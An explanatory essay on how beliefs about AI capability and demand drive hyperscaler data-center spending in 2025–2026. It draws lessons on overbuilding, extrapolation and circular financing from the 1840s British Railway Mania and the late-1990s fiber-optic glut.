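# How investors' and executives' beliefs about AI capability shape the building of computing capacity

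## From a belief about AI to a data center

A data center is a building full of computers, together with the power lines and cooling equipment that keep them running. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use data centers to produce models, the programs behind chatbots and coding tools, and to run them for users. The long computation that produces a model is called a training run, and the computation that serves its users is called inference. Both require computing capacity, or compute, which engineers measure in chips, arithmetic operations or electrical power. Since about 2024, companies that want to build frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time, have been buying enormous quantities of compute.

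In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a data center campus that draws one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. For a 200-megawatt site, which uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American households, he estimates $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for the power supply. Investors and executives have to commit that money years before the site opens, without knowing what AI models will be able to do by then or what customers will pay for them, so their decision depends on what they believe about both.

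### Who holds the money

A capital allocator is anyone who decides where large sums of money go. Several groups of allocators each control one step in getting a data center built and running.

Chief executives and finance chiefs control company budgets. The most important budgets are those of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers and rent out computing over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) lead the group, and most analysts add Oracle and Meta, which builds mainly for its own services. The relevant part of their budgets is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Executives usually publish a forecast of the year's capex, called "guidance", and revise it each quarter, so outsiders can see their plans change.

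Fund managers and other shareholders cannot set a company's budget, but they can drive down its share price in response to one. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes a week in late October 2026 when Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, the worst in the company's history, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent and Microsoft's rose about 4 percent. Capital spending was only part of the reason for Alphabet's fall, since its search business had also slowed. Share prices matter more once a company needs outside money. Meta said that month that it would create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work.

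Lenders control the spending that a company cannot cover from its own earnings, and that portion is growing. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five big spenders' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Some of the borrowing is ordinary corporate debt. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), through which central banks cooperate, counted more than $100 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2025. Much of the rest comes from banks and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and projects. These lenders finance buildings more readily than chips. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a data center and its power supply, while the hyperscalers pay for most of the computers themselves.

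Shareholders and lenders can judge the same company differently. BIS economists observed in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that share prices had run far ahead of pricing in debt markets. Part of the gap may exist because a shareholder's gains have no fixed limit if AI earns a fortune, while a lender gets back at most the loan and interest, and so has more reason to focus on what could go wrong.

Venture investors buy stakes in young private companies and have paid for much of the work of AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 neither lab had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh judged that neither could support a large data center loan alone. Instead they rent computing capacity from hyperscalers, whose credit lenders trust, so money from venture investors becomes orders for cloud companies. Some cloud companies also invest in the labs that rent from them. Carpinelli,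 Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, note that Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Circular financing occurs when a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. It makes the supplier's revenue weaker evidence that outsiders want the product.

The last group is the suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them, other companies supply memory and assemble servers, and utilities connect the site to the grid. Their executives decide how far to trust a customer's order before they spend on a new factory or power line. A binding contract shifts some of the risk of that spending to the buyer, and the contracts have become very large. Alphabet told investors that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments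 at the end of September 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

### What they have to believe

Accounts of the boom often run together three beliefs that call for different evidence.

A capability belief is about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a given date. A demand belief is about how much customers will pay to use AI. For example, Amazon's management told analysts in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow more than 40 percent in each of 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. A belief about rivals concerns how much capacity competitors will open, and when.

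An investor or executive who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do can still lose money, because customers may take years to reorganize around it, or competition may push the price of its work down toward the cost of running the chips. The same belief about rivals can also support opposite decisions. Expecting rivals to open a lot of capacity is a reason to build less, because the price of compute will fall. It is also a reason to build more if the company that falls behind loses the market for good. Competition neglect is the error of planning for a rise in demand while underestimating how much rivals will build to meet it.

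The evidence that allocators go on comes in a handful of forms:

- Demonstrations, in which a developer shows a system doing a task that the developer picked.
- First-hand use, in which an executive or fund manager tries a model on familiar work.
- Benchmark scores, which rank models on a fixed set of test tasks.
- Letters and essays, in which an investor or an AI executive argues for a forecast.
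- Revenue figures, which bear most directly on demand and arrive late.
- Rivals' purchases, which reveal what competitors believe, whether or not they are right.

The first three are relevant to AI's capability but barely to demand for it. An executive who raises a budget after a striking demonstration has changed their belief about capability and assumed the rest, including demand.

### Once round the loop

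Meta's spending in 2026 shows how an executive's belief about AI can lead to the building of data centers. In January its executives planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, a budget based on Mark Zuckerberg's conviction that Meta should develop some of the world's most advanced AI. Meta then ordered chips, buildings and power, and construction followed. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In October the company released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. A week or so later, in a statement published with Meta's results, Zuckerberg told shareholders that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). The shares rose more than 5 percent in after-hours trading, and Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 guidance to $135 billion, the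 top of the January range.

A belief about AI led to a budget, which led to orders and construction. Meta used the new computers for training runs and services, and a new model led to a revised belief. The release of Muse Wonder strengthened the belief about capability, because it is good evidence about what Meta can build, but left the belief about demand mostly unchanged. The revenue that pleased shareholders came from a company whose business was already large and growing without the model. Meta also conceded that Muse was "very compute-intensive to run," with profit depending on a tenfold improvement in cost efficiency that management expects within a year.

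Spending and model releases are also only loosely linked in time. A model released in October ran on equipment that Meta had ordered well before, and much of the money it spent that quarter will support later models and services. Other parts of the loop move faster than construction. A chip order becomes revenue for the chipmaker long before the chip earns anything for its buyer, so an investor who takes that revenue as proof of demand for AI is partly relying on what other investors and executives believe.

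### What a two-year wait does to a forecast

Lead time, the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it, varies by part of the project. Grid connections and permits take several years, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Meta will begin paying rent on a Texas data center in 2028 and on one in Louisiana in 2029. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, with start dates as late as its 2031 fiscal year. Two years is a convenient round figure for working out the consequences of the delay.

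Suppose a company has one unit of computing capacity, all of it in use, and new capacity takes two years to open. Its planners expect demand to triple every year, so they order enough to have 3 × 3 = 9 units by then. If demand only doubles each year, it reaches 2 × 2 = 4 units, and more than half of the equipment sits idle. This is overbuilding, which means installing more capacity than demand supports when the capacity opens. Underbuilding happens if the planners expect demand to double each year and order enough to have 4 units, but demand triples. Customers then want 9 units, and the company turns away more than half of the business it could have had.

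The planners' error compounds over the lead time. With a one-year wait, the optimistic planners would have filled two thirds of their capacity. With a three-year wait, they would have filled 8 units out of 27, or 30 percent. Such forecasts usually come from extrapolation, the assumption that recent growth will continue for longer than it typically does.

An overbuilder whose demand keeps doubling will grow into its 9 units in about 14 months, if it can afford to wait and nobody else adds capacity. If demand stalls, the surplus remains and the computers age. In its accounts, Alphabet assumes that servers and networking equipment, about 65 percent of its recent technical spending, last six years and that its data centers last seven to forty. The cost of underbuilding is harder to see because it leaves no idle buildings. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that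 "we still have demand that exceeds supply." That describes underbuilding, though it refers to demand at current prices, and part of the demand for cloud computing comes from AI labs that pay with investors' money.

The correction affects suppliers most. After one year, the planners who expected demand to triple annually see that it has doubled, and they lower their forecast. Under the old forecast, they would now have ordered another 18 units, to reach 27 a year after the 9 open. Under the new one, they need only 8 units by then, and 9 are already on the way. Their new orders fall from 18 to zero, although their customers' use of AI is still doubling every year.

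Companies can forecast demand correctly and still fall into competition neglect. If two companies both correctly predict that customers will want 4 units in two years, and each plans to supply 3, together they will open 6, 2 more than customers want.

### How much money

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings, and compared the total with the size of the American economy.

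| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five firms, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Spending was flat between 2022 and 2023, so nearly all the growth came afterward. The totals are rough because they include Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and leave out smaller builders, such as xAI and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, that together spent about $38 billion in 2025. The spending is also worldwide but is measured as a share of American output. Carpinelli and colleagues add that the United States imports much of the hardware, so AI investment contributes less to GDP growth than the totals suggest.

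Wachter and Wachter published their forecast in June, and companies have since raised their spending plans. By the end of October, Fitzgerald's tally of 2026 guidance was $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta and about $170 billion for Microsoft, a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. In January, guidance from the same four companies totaled roughly $640 billion. Adding the $65 billion forecast for Oracle brings the October total to about $795 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Companies sometimes revise guidance without changing their beliefs. Microsoft had just lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside developers were late in delivering capacity.

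No firm in the tally had given a dollar figure for 2027 spending, though Amazon's executives expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet's expected a significant increase. Gerut quotes an S&P Global researcher's forecast of $1.2 trillion for technology infrastructure that year, up from $790 billion in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects capex at nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had recently raised its forecast of 2027 growth from 50 to 60 percent. On its 2026 base of $957 billion, those ten percentage points add about $96 billion, more than Alphabet's capex in 2025.

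A natural comparison for AI spending is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers could use. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecom investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, while Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the peak at 1.2 percent in 2000. By either estimate, AI spending was close to the telecom peak in 2025 and is well past it in 2026. But telecom was only one part of the 1990s boom. Advisor Perspectives (2025) pointed out that other companies were buying large amounts of computer equipment and software at the same time, and that the total rise in technology investment was much larger than the rise AI had brought by October 2025.

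Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American railroad investment averaged about 2.4 percent of GDP from 1865 to 1890, and telecom investment about 0.8 percent from 1996 to 2003. He projects that AI investment will average 3.6 percent from 2025 to 2032, up from the 2.8 percent he projected in March. Both projections rely heavily on projects that developers have announced or planned, some of which may never open. In its June 2026 annual report, covered by Fortune (2026), the BIS likened the scale and pace of AI investment to earlier booms that "ended with an eventual reversal in investment" and brought on recessions.

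## British railways in the 1830s and 1840s

Britain built its early railways in two bursts of speculation, one in the mid-1830s and a much larger one, the Railway Mania, in the mid-1840s. People who held on to their shares from the 1830s were earning good dividends a decade later. In the Mania, shareholders lost nearly two thirds of the market value of their railways. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, argues that the success of the 1830s investments helped to cause the later losses, because investors in the 1840s remembered that earlier warnings had proved wrong and ignored new ones that were right.

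### The boom that paid

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, about 30 miles long, opened in 1830 and, to most people's surprise, made its money mainly from passengers. Promoters extrapolated from that one example to long lines between other cities, and at the peak of the excitement investors committed more than 8 percent of a year's GDP to them. Share prices collapsed in 1837. Construction cost about twice the estimates, and the heaviest spending came in 1838 and 1839, during a financial crisis. In January 1840 most of the main lines, excluding the three best, were worth £14.9 million on the stock market, although shareholders had paid £18 million into them.

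Traffic came once the lines opened. Odlyzko follows a hypothetical investor who held one £50 share in what became the London and South Western Railway and took up every new share the company offered. By the end of 1843, this investor would have paid £95.50 in total and owned shares worth £172. A year later, dividends were almost 10 percent a year on the money invested. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill had written in 1836 that it seemed absurd to expect both this line and the Great Western to pay.

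That company did better than most. Average returns on railway equity were about 4.4 percent in 1843 and 5.1 percent in 1844. Government bonds yielded 3 percent at the time, and promoters had promised 10 to 15. Investors had earned a fair premium for a long and anxious wait, but by 1845, with share prices soaring, many remembered the early railways as more successful than they had been. When *The Times* attacked the new railway schemes that autumn, one defender answered that the old companies were "triumphant successes."

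### Counting coaches

The earlier success helped cause the Mania, as did recovering harvests in 1843 and 1844 and falling interest rates. But investors had lost money on banks and foreign ventures, and railways were the only popular investment of the 1830s that had held up. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament authorized only 91 more miles that year, then 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

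Promoters based the case for each line on a revenue forecast, and *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reconstructs their standard method. They hired "traffic takers," who usually posted observers on the roads day and night for two weeks to count stagecoaches. The traffic takers assumed ten passengers to a four-horse coach and eight to a two-horse coach. They doubled the total, because they expected a railway to tempt more people to travel, and multiplied it by a fare of about twopence a mile. They then added revenue from the freight already moving by road, with no allowance for growth in freight.

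This method had a good record. In 1836 the promoters of six lines forecast combined revenue of £1,046,000 a year. The lines earned £841,000 in 1843, and by about 1845 growth had brought them within 5 or 10 percent of the forecast. Much of this accuracy was luck. Traffic takers had expected people to ride the full length of a line, but most made short trips between stations. Far more people traveled than expected, which made up for the shorter trips.

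Railway directors preferred to talk about passenger numbers. The Midland Railway carried 1.81 million people in 1845, though the promoters of the lines that formed it had forecast only 551,000. Almost everyone, including opponents of the railways, came to believe that traffic had far exceeded the forecasts, and hardly anyone noticed that revenue had not. So when traffic takers forecast a return of about 7 percent on the lines of 1845, investors treated that as a minimum and hoped for 10 percent.

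### What the public figures implied

Investors could have tested those hopes without inside information. The government taxed stagecoaches by licensed capacity, and George Porter, the Board of Trade's head of statistics, used the licenses to estimate that passengers had traveled 358 million miles by coach in 1834. Odlyzko applies the traffic takers' method to the whole country, doubling Porter's figure to 717 million miles. At twopence a mile (240 pence to the pound), that comes to about £6 million a year. In 1845 freight brought in £56 for every £100 from passengers, which adds about £3 million. Railways that replaced most of the country's coaches could therefore expect about £9 million a year.

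British railways had revenue of about £6 million in 1845. The traffic takers' forecasts for the lines authorized from 1844 to 1846, added to the revenue of existing lines, came to at least £24 million a year. Odlyzko thinks the total was so high most likely because several lines had each counted the same coach passengers. By late 1846 investors could see that the industry's capital would pass £200 million by about 1850. The 10 percent dividend they hoped for would then require £20 million of profit, and therefore £30 million of revenue if running costs took a third of revenue.

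The £9 million figure was too low because the method did not allow for economic growth. Railways took in £14.4 million in 1851. Companies had built only about half of the mileage authorized from 1844 to 1846. For the lines that opened, the traffic takers' forecasts implied total revenue of roughly £16 million, which was closer to actual revenue than the £9 million figure was. So an investor could have used the coach figures to see that £30 million was out of reach, but not to predict what railways would earn.

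Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, published a simpler calculation in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1846. Existing lines earned about £3,000 a mile and paid about 5 percent. For 9,000 miles of railway to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year and make 153 million journeys instead of 34 million. The calculation took up about 200 words of a 25,000-word article, and Lardner did not say that investors were heading for a loss.

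### Why the sceptics failed

The Mania had powerful critics, among them *The Times*, the *Economist* and James Morrison, a rich merchant and member of Parliament. They mostly argued that the country could afford to spend only £20 million or perhaps £30 million a year on building railways, and that beyond this shareholders would run out of money and have to sell cheaply, as many had in the late 1830s. Investors could answer that people who kept paying in the 1830s had done well. Odlyzko suspects that such warnings may even have encouraged investment.

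John Ramsay McCulloch, the most prominent British economist of the day, expected many of the new lines to ruin their backers. He had been saying much the same since 1832, and the lines of the 1830s had proved him wrong. Other critics had predicted disaster in 1844, and by 1845 it had not come. Campbell, Turner and Walker's *The role of the media in a bubble* (2012) found no evidence that the tone of press coverage worsened or ended the Mania.

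### Why building outlasted the share prices

The index of railway share prices that Odlyzko uses peaked at 167.9 in July 1845 and had fallen 64 percent, to 60.5, by late 1849. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, cite estimates that put this spending at 5.7 percent of GDP in 1846, 6.7 percent in 1847 and 4.7 percent in 1848. The 1847 figure is more than two and a half times the share of American GDP that spending by the five big AI companies is expected to reach in 2026.

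The delay came partly from the way companies sold shares. A buyer of a £50 share might put down only £2 and owe the rest. As work went on, the directors issued "calls" for another £3 or £5 every few months, and a shareholder who did not pay could be sued or lose the shares. During the earlier boom, some owners had paid other people to take their shares to escape future calls. Much of the money companies spent in 1847 was therefore money investors had promised in 1845.

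Shareholders could still vote to abandon a line, and many did. By 1851, companies had opened only about half of the nearly 9,800 miles that Parliament authorized from 1844 to 1848. But finishing a half-built line often made sense. Suppose a line will cost £30,000 a mile and earn a profit of £600 a mile each year, a return of 2 percent. Once the company has spent £20,000, the last £10,000 brings in the whole £600, a return of 6 percent. Many investors also believed that the calls were holding share prices down, as they had in the 1830s, and expected a recovery when construction stopped. Instead, share prices reached their lowest point in 1849, when companies sharply cut their dividends.

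### Who lost, and why

These figures for the whole industry come from Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*.

| | 1845 | 1847 | 1849 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,536 | 3,945 | 5,996 | 6,890 |
| Construction cost per mile | £35,000 | £31,700 | £35,200 | £35,100 |
| Annual revenue per mile | £3,470 | £2,870 | £2,100 | £2,220 |

The fall in revenue per mile may be overstated, since total revenue of £6 million in 1845 works out at only about £2,400 a mile. But the averages also make the new lines look better than they were, because the old ones kept earning well. Promoters had said new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and earn £2,000 a mile each year. Most cost 50 to 100 percent more and earned £1,000 to £1,500. The East Anglian Railway planned to spend £8,786 a mile and spent £18,342. It forecast revenue of £1,070 a mile and was earning £687 in 1855.

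Moderate forecasting errors compounded. Lines authorized in 1845 were projected to earn about £11.40 of revenue and £7 of profit a year on each £100 of capital. If revenue falls 35 percent short, running costs take half of revenue instead of 40 percent, and construction costs £150 instead of £100, the profit is £3.70 on £150, a return of about 2.5 percent.

Investors had judged new railways by the returns on the lines of the 1830s, but those lines had taken the best routes. Campbell and Turner found that districts that gained a railway between 1843 and 1850 had substantially smaller and sparser populations than those that already had one. At the York and North Midland Railway, a shareholders' committee calculated that lines authorized before 1845 were earning 7.65 percent after interest, compared with 4.15 percent for lines authorized in 1845 and 0.07 percent for those authorized in 1846.

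Charlotte Brontë owned shares in that company, which were issued at £50, rose to £120 and fell to £20 by late 1849. Ordinary shareholders like her bore most of the loss. Lenders did well, as did shareholders of smaller lines that bigger companies had bought or leased at high prices, and most owners of preference shares, which receive dividends first. Parliament had limited railway borrowing, so few companies went bankrupt.

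Many people blamed the poor returns on fraud, above all that of George Hudson, the "Railway King," whose false accounts came to light in 1849. Odlyzko argues that dishonest accounts hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them, since construction stayed just as expensive after investors became vigilant. Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* found that railway insiders invested substantial sums of their own and did no better than other experienced investors. Insiders swindling the public would probably have done better.

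### Short-sighted or deluded

Odlyzko calls the Mania a collective hallucination, because the public figures contradicted what investors believed. Campbell reached a milder verdict in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012), which compares established railways with 22 other large companies in every week from 1843 to 1850. Judged by their current dividends, the railways looked overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks, but Campbell found no overpricing after allowing for how much their dividends grew over the next few years. On this account, investors forecast the near future well and priced railways like any other share, but could not foresee the economic downturn, the spread of competing lines or the accounting scandals.

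Both accounts describe investors extrapolating, but they differ over whether the mistake was avoidable. The evidence on the spread of new lines favors Odlyzko. Parliament's approvals were public by August 1846, yet Campbell's index of established railways held steady through that year and began its long decline only in January 1847. Campbell's account of investors' thinking is more convincing. Dividends were rising until 1847, and to use the coach figures, investors would have had to make a calculation that almost nobody thought of, with a method that missed economic growth.

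Campbell and Turner explain the companies' behavior by comparing the expansion to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Railways as a group might have done best if none had expanded, but once rivals began to build, a company that didn't expand risked losing its traffic. The share of network segments with no alternative route fell from 67 percent in 1843 to 29 percent by 1850. Managers saw their rivals' plans and built in response, so this was not competition neglect. The comparison may overstate the danger of losing traffic, though, because a long detour is no use for a ten-mile trip. A writer in the *Economist* pointed out in 1848 that most rival lines could compete for only a small portion of each other's passengers.

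### What was left

By 1851 Britain had nearly three times as much railway as in 1845, but the lines were not in the best places. The economist Mark Casson designed an alternative network that would have served Britain in 1914 with 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000 and cost about 25 percent less to build. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts that estimate and traces much of the waste to the 1830s and 1840s, but doubts that government planners would have avoided it. Planners would probably also have favored direct lines between big cities, which Robert Peel, prime minister in the early years of the Railway Mania, publicly praised.

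In 1846 Morrison predicted that British railways might earn profits of £28 million a year within 20 or 30 years, and they did so in 1875. Investors had been counting on roughly that much by 1850 or 1851.

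## The fiber-optic boom of 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s American telecommunications companies buried millions of miles of optical fiber, the glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. By 2002 they were using about 3 percent of it. Their investors made much the same mistake as the British railway investors, who took a few good years as a guide to the future. This time the mistake was tied to a specific claim, repeated by executives, analysts and government officials, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996 but was false for the rest of the boom.

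### From one company's network to the whole internet

The number came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect local networks to each other. Dreazen (2002), in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the number's first formal appearance to a 1997 paper from the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell.

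About a year after one employee estimated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, the US Commerce Department published the estimate in its report *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Margherio, Henry and colleagues (1998) credited it to UUNET on page 8, but on page 2 they stated it as fact, a few lines after conceding that reliable statistics on the internet were "hard to find." The Associated Press then repeated the figure to newspaper readers with the attribution "the government said."

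The claim may not have been about traffic. Odlyzko later reviewed talks and papers by O'Dell and John Sidgmore, a senior WorldCom executive, and concluded that from 1997 on they were mostly describing capacity, the amount of data that lines could carry, and only UUNET's capacity rather than the whole industry's. Capacity can outgrow traffic for years because companies install lines ahead of demand, and one company can outgrow the industry by taking customers from its rivals. Sidgmore said fairly openly at a 1998 conference that UUNET was gaining market share and that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. When another industry insider, Bob Lucky, asked about the growth of traffic, Sidgmore answered with the growth of capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the difference.

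Misunderstanding does not excuse WorldCom, though. People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic, and in September 2000 its chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. A few months later O'Dell wrote in an email, which Odlyzko kept, that traffic was doubling and capacity growing eightfold each year. Even the claims about capacity were imprecise. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002) reports that O'Dell spoke of tenfold annual growth in a talk in May 2000, while the slides showed sevenfold growth, or a doubling every 130 days.

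By 2002 WorldCom officials conceded that internet traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied that anyone had meant to mislead. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and by then a WorldCom executive, called the figure an honest description of the orders the company was getting.

### What the number implies

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 12.6 in a year (2^(365/100)). Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic had about doubled each year since 1997. The last row of the table shows what happens to a company that builds for 12.6-fold annual growth when traffic doubles each year.

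| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic doubles every 100 days | × 12.6 | × 158 | × 1,980 |
| Traffic doubles every year | × 2 | × 4 | × 8 |
| Share of the new capacity in use | 16% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Coffman and Odlyzko had incomplete data, and by "doubling" they meant growth of anywhere from 70 to 150 percent a year. Even 150 percent a year would multiply traffic by less than 16 over three years, which is too little to support the statistic. They estimated that American backbones carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000, an eight- or ninefold increase.

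They also showed that people could see the problem without traffic data. At the end of 1994 the main backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. If that had doubled every three months, as one common version of the claim held, traffic at the end of 2000 would have reached 250 million terabytes a month. Each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving 5 megabits a second, day and night. According to CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, most people in 2001 were still connecting for about an hour a day. Their modems ran at less than a hundredth of 5 megabits a second.

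The claim survived partly because it had once been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly prices brought the general public online, and then growth slowed to its early-1990s rate.

### How it reached the budgets

Analysts repeated the story to investors. In April 1998 Jack Grubman of the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney recommended Level 3, a network builder that had just sold shares to the public, because "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." Bandwidth is the rate at which a line can carry data. Founders built rapid traffic growth into their business plans. *Irrational Exuberance*, a review of the bust by consultants in the magazine strategy+business, describes plan after plan in which traffic doubled every month or two, faster than UUNET's figure.

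Planners then made a second mistake, which Odlyzko thinks did as much damage. They applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the entire long-distance network, most of which carried other traffic. At the end of 1997 the internet used about 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling every year. Companies' private data lines used 45 percent and grew by 40 percent a year, and telephone calls used another 45 percent and grew by 10 percent. After four years at those rates, internet demand would have grown 16-fold, private-line demand 3.8-fold and telephone demand 1.5-fold. Weighted by their 1997 shares, total demand would have been 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7, or 4 times its 1997 level.

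Capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years. Companies installed five times as many miles of fiber, and new equipment that sent many colors of light down a single strand raised each strand's capacity about 100-fold. With the old equipment, five times the fiber would have been close to the right amount for four times the demand. Much of the glut therefore came from the new equipment, which also increased the capacity of fiber already in the ground.

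If internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days from the end of 1997, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold by the end of 2001, and a network with 500 times the capacity would have been badly overloaded. Companies that believed this statistic would not have seen a glut, because by their own assumption they were building too little.

### Who could have known better

NSFNET, the government-funded internet backbone, published careful measurements of internet traffic until it closed in 1995. The private companies that took over did not release their figures. The best statistics from the boom years were probably those the Justice Department gathered when WorldCom tried to merge with Sprint, but, as Odlyzko noted in *Internet growth myths* (2001), the department did not publish them.

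Engineers at the large backbone companies could judge the claim without the government's files, because they could see how much data they exchanged with UUNET, which customers it was winning and how much equipment its suppliers were delivering. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network engineers' mailing list what they had thought at the time. Those who had worked at large networks since the early 1990s were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false. Those who had arrived later, or who worked at small providers, tended to believe it. Some had watched their own traffic grow a thousandfold in two years and assumed that everyone else's had too.

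The engineers who knew that growth was slower than people believed kept quiet. Some felt it would be disloyal to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. At Genuity, a smaller backbone company, managers decided that reporting slower growth might lead customers to think Genuity was losing market share. The false belief in explosive growth also helped anyone who wanted a bigger budget, because it discouraged close questions about expansion plans.

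Odlyzko saw this last motive at work inside AT&T. At the end of 2000, the managers of WorldNet, AT&T's internet service, were telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both of AT&T's research laboratory, had published an estimate that it was only doubling each year, but WorldNet's managers had not heard of it until customers asked about the difference. At a meeting, Odlyzko persuaded them that the lower estimate was right. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, when the managers had thought it was shrinking. Many of them looked disappointed. Odlyzko thought this was because they had believed in the boom, and because the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from the corporation.

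Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), an early sceptical paper, put growth at about 100 percent a year only months after the Commerce Department's report appeared. Other evidence was on public websites. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where British networks pass traffic to each other, said that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so, but the exchange's own statistics showed a doubling time of roughly 180 to 230 days. Britain's academic network announced in 1998 that users had rushed to fill a transatlantic link whose capacity it had just doubled, which seemed to confirm Grubman's view of demand. Its published logs, however, show that traffic rose by less than a third.

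People with money at stake had little reason to check the figures. Investment banks earned fees by raising funds for the networks, and private equity investors often trusted each other's checks instead of doing their own. In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), Odlyzko calls gullibility the principal cause of bubbles and writes that business leaders had lost the ability to tell 2 from 10. But his account of AT&T suggests a mix of gullibility and self-interest, with people believing a figure more readily because it helped them.

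### Loans from the equipment makers

Many new network companies had little money, so the manufacturers of their switches and lasers lent it to them. Starr (2002), in *The Great Telecom Implosion*, names Lucent, Nortel, Motorola, Alcatel and Cisco among the lenders. This was an earlier form of circular financing. Because the manufacturers were funding their own sales, those sales overstated the demand for networks. When a customer failed, the manufacturer lost the loan, and its nearly new equipment could then be resold second-hand and compete with its new products.

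The loans also weakened a check on bad forecasts. A manufacturer's treasury department was supposed to study a start-up's business plan before lending to it. But start-ups chose suppliers partly by the credit on offer, and sales staff, under pressure to meet quarterly targets, treated the review as a formality. According to the strategy+business account, the sales staff usually got their way during the boom. When they did, a start-up could borrow on the basis of a traffic forecast that neither company had examined.

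Equipment makers would have lost orders even if they had not lent money to their customers, because customers with idle fiber stop buying equipment. The loans added bad debts to those losses. Noam (2006) describes an industry in which capital investment fell by half and equipment manufacturing collapsed.

### The crash

Around 2000, telecom executives began to notice that there was too little demand for all their companies, and they cut prices to compete for it. The price of long-haul bandwidth fell 65 percent in each of the two years to 2002, to about an eighth of its former level. By then most of the long-haul data companies had filed for bankruptcy. Starr counted 23 telecom bankruptcies up to September 2002, including WorldCom's in July, the largest in American history at the time. Half a million people had lost their jobs, telecom shares had lost about $2 trillion in value, and the industry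 owed about $1 trillion.

It is harder to say how much of the building was waste. Odlyzko's *Technology manias* (2008) estimates the excess American investment at about $150 billion, including roughly $100 billion in long-haul fiber that he considers wasted. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes his estimate of another $50 billion in other countries. The best-known evidence is the share of fiber in use, which was 5 percent in June 2001 according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* and 2.7 percent in 2002 according to the research firm TeleGeography.

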